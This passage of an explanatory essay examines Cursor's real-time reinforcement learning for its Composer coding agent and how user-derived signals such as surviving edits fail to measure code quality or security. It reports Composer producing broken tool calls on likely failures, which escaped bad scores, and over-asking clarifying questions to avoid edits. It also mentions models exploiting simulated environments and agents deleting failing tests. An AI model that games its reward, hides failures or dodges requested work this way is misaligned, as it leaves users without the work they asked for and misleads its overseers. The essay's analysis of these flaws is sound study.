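The annotators also looked for stock phrases that recurred across conversations, which could catch unnecessary goodbyes. But they ranked answers by how engaging they were, and the project overall aimed to increase engagement. Careful annotation therefore made the signal less noisy, but the signal still did not measure whether answers were true.

### A new version every five hours

Programmers judge a coding agent partly by what they do with its code. Cursor makes a code editor whose Composer model can read files, edit code and run commands. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. It is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, so Cursor also trains on real use. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described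 the process:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to Composer and converts their responses into scores.
2. Training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
3. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests to check that it has not become noticeably worse.
4. If the results are good, users get the new version.

A full cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the scores apply to the version that users were working with. If Composer had already stopped making a mistake by the time complaints about it reached the training system, training on those complaints could overcorrect.

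In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. Delays also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users even if the code was no better.

### What a surviving edit means

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain how Cursor measures the quality of its agent in A/B tests. The company calculates the fraction of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read users' replies. Cursor treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in a stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) as a reliable sign of failure.

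The stack trace is the better evidence because it usually means something has gone wrong, though the agent's edit may not have caused it. A user may move on because the code works or because its fault has not appeared yet. Code can also stay in place because nobody has looked at the file since, and a user may delete good code after changing their mind about the feature.

The result also depends on how a company counts surviving code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines of code, some from agents and some from people, in 215 software projects. It compared the lines in many ways, such as counting each line separately or grouping lines that developers had added together. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed code from the autonomous agent Devin sooner than human code. Only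 three found this after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Cursor doesn't state which methods it used to calculate its 2.28%, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the figure is.

An agent can also improve this measure by attempting less. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which 90% survive, and 20 difficult ones, of which 40% survive. In total, 80 of its 100 edits survive. If the agent stops attempting the difficult ones, 72 of its 80 edits survive. The survival rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users get eight fewer edits that they want to keep. At one point, Composer's training pushed it toward attempting less.

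### Failures missing from the data

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing structured requests called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer made broken calls deliberately, but this could happen without any intention. When Composer attempted a hard task and failed, the bad score made such attempts less likely. Broken calls never got a bad score, so they could become more common as attempts became rarer. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

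Discarding these examples could also have made the failure rate look too low. Suppose an agent fails 200 of 1,000 tasks. If 100 of those failures become broken calls and drop out of the data, the measured rate falls from 20% to 11% (100 of 900), although users still face 200 failures. A chatbot company makes the same mistake if it calculates its thumbs-down rate only from answers that appeared on the screen, which leaves out requests that produced an error message. Cursor now tracks tool errors separately and alerts its engineers when unexplained ones become too frequent.

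In the other fault, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, but has not published the new formula.

The scoring of an earlier Cursor model helps to explain the incentive. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe Tab, which suggests code as the user types. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

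0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by suggesting nothing when *p* is below 25%, which suits a tool that offers suggestions unasked. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both changes are relative to the old version, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions.

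Composer's users have asked for something, so an agent that avoids difficult requests is much less useful. If its edits had the same scores and a question scored 0, it would score highest by asking a question whenever an edit had less than a 25% chance of success. Scoring each question at −0.1 would lower that threshold to 15%, but it would also discourage necessary questions, such as which of two databases to delete. Cursor has separate tests for how its models handle ambiguous requests and whether they edit code when the user has only asked a question. Unlike a count of edits, these tests can distinguish useful caution from avoidance.

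### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating when real users provide the scores. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring gets a higher score, but real users still need code that works. They write that each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, gives some support to their criticism of simulations. He says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment and will try tricks to get a better reward there.

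But neither of Cursor's two faults clearly shows users exposing cheating. Cursor discovered the excessive questions by monitoring the edit rate, and Jackson and colleagues do not explain how it found the broken tool calls. Both faults may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance could not correct the model while the scoring ignored the behaviour that caused it. Both accounts also come from the companies themselves. The companies' willingness to admit faults makes the accounts more believable, but they could describe only the faults they had found.

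Whether users expose a fault depends on whether they notice it:

| Fault in the agent's code | What the user is likely to notice | What Cursor's signals would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes when it starts | An error message at once | Failure |
| A "Save" button does nothing | The problem, on first use | Failure |
| A date is wrong in leap years | Nothing until 29 February | Success |
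| A login page stores passwords unencrypted | Nothing, unless somebody reads the code | Success |
| The agent deletes a test that its code failed | The remaining tests pass | Success |

Cursor's claim is plausible for the first two faults. An agent might pass a weak benchmark with a button that only looks right, but a user who clicks it will soon find that it doesn't work. A benchmark can be better than users at catching the other three. Its designers can test the date function on 29 February, scan the login page for security flaws, and check whether the agent deleted any tests. But they can only test for faults they have thought of, and users may run into unexpected ones.

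Independent evidence also suggests that users miss security flaws. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their work with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. They compared collaborative sessions with "vibe coding", in which the agent writes at least 99% of the code that the user saves to the project:

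| | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's code that users saved | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| New security warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Users kept more of the code from vibe coding, yet it produced about three times as many security warnings, which suggests that surviving code is not a good sign of security. Complaints did not reflect the difference either, since users objected to about 46% of Claude Code's responses whichever way they worked. The warnings came from an automatic scanner and may include false alarms, and people may use vibe coding for different kinds of projects. Baumann and colleagues suggest that users may have kept more code because they checked it less carefully.

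Timing also limits what Composer can learn from users. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, which is long enough for users to notice a crash but far too soon for them to notice a leap-year error. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But users could still miss an unencrypted password in a finished result. Cursor could find out how much its users miss by running a security scanner on the edits they kept and those they rejected. If the scanner found flaws equally often in comparable edits from both groups, a user's decision to keep an edit would be no evidence that the code was secure.
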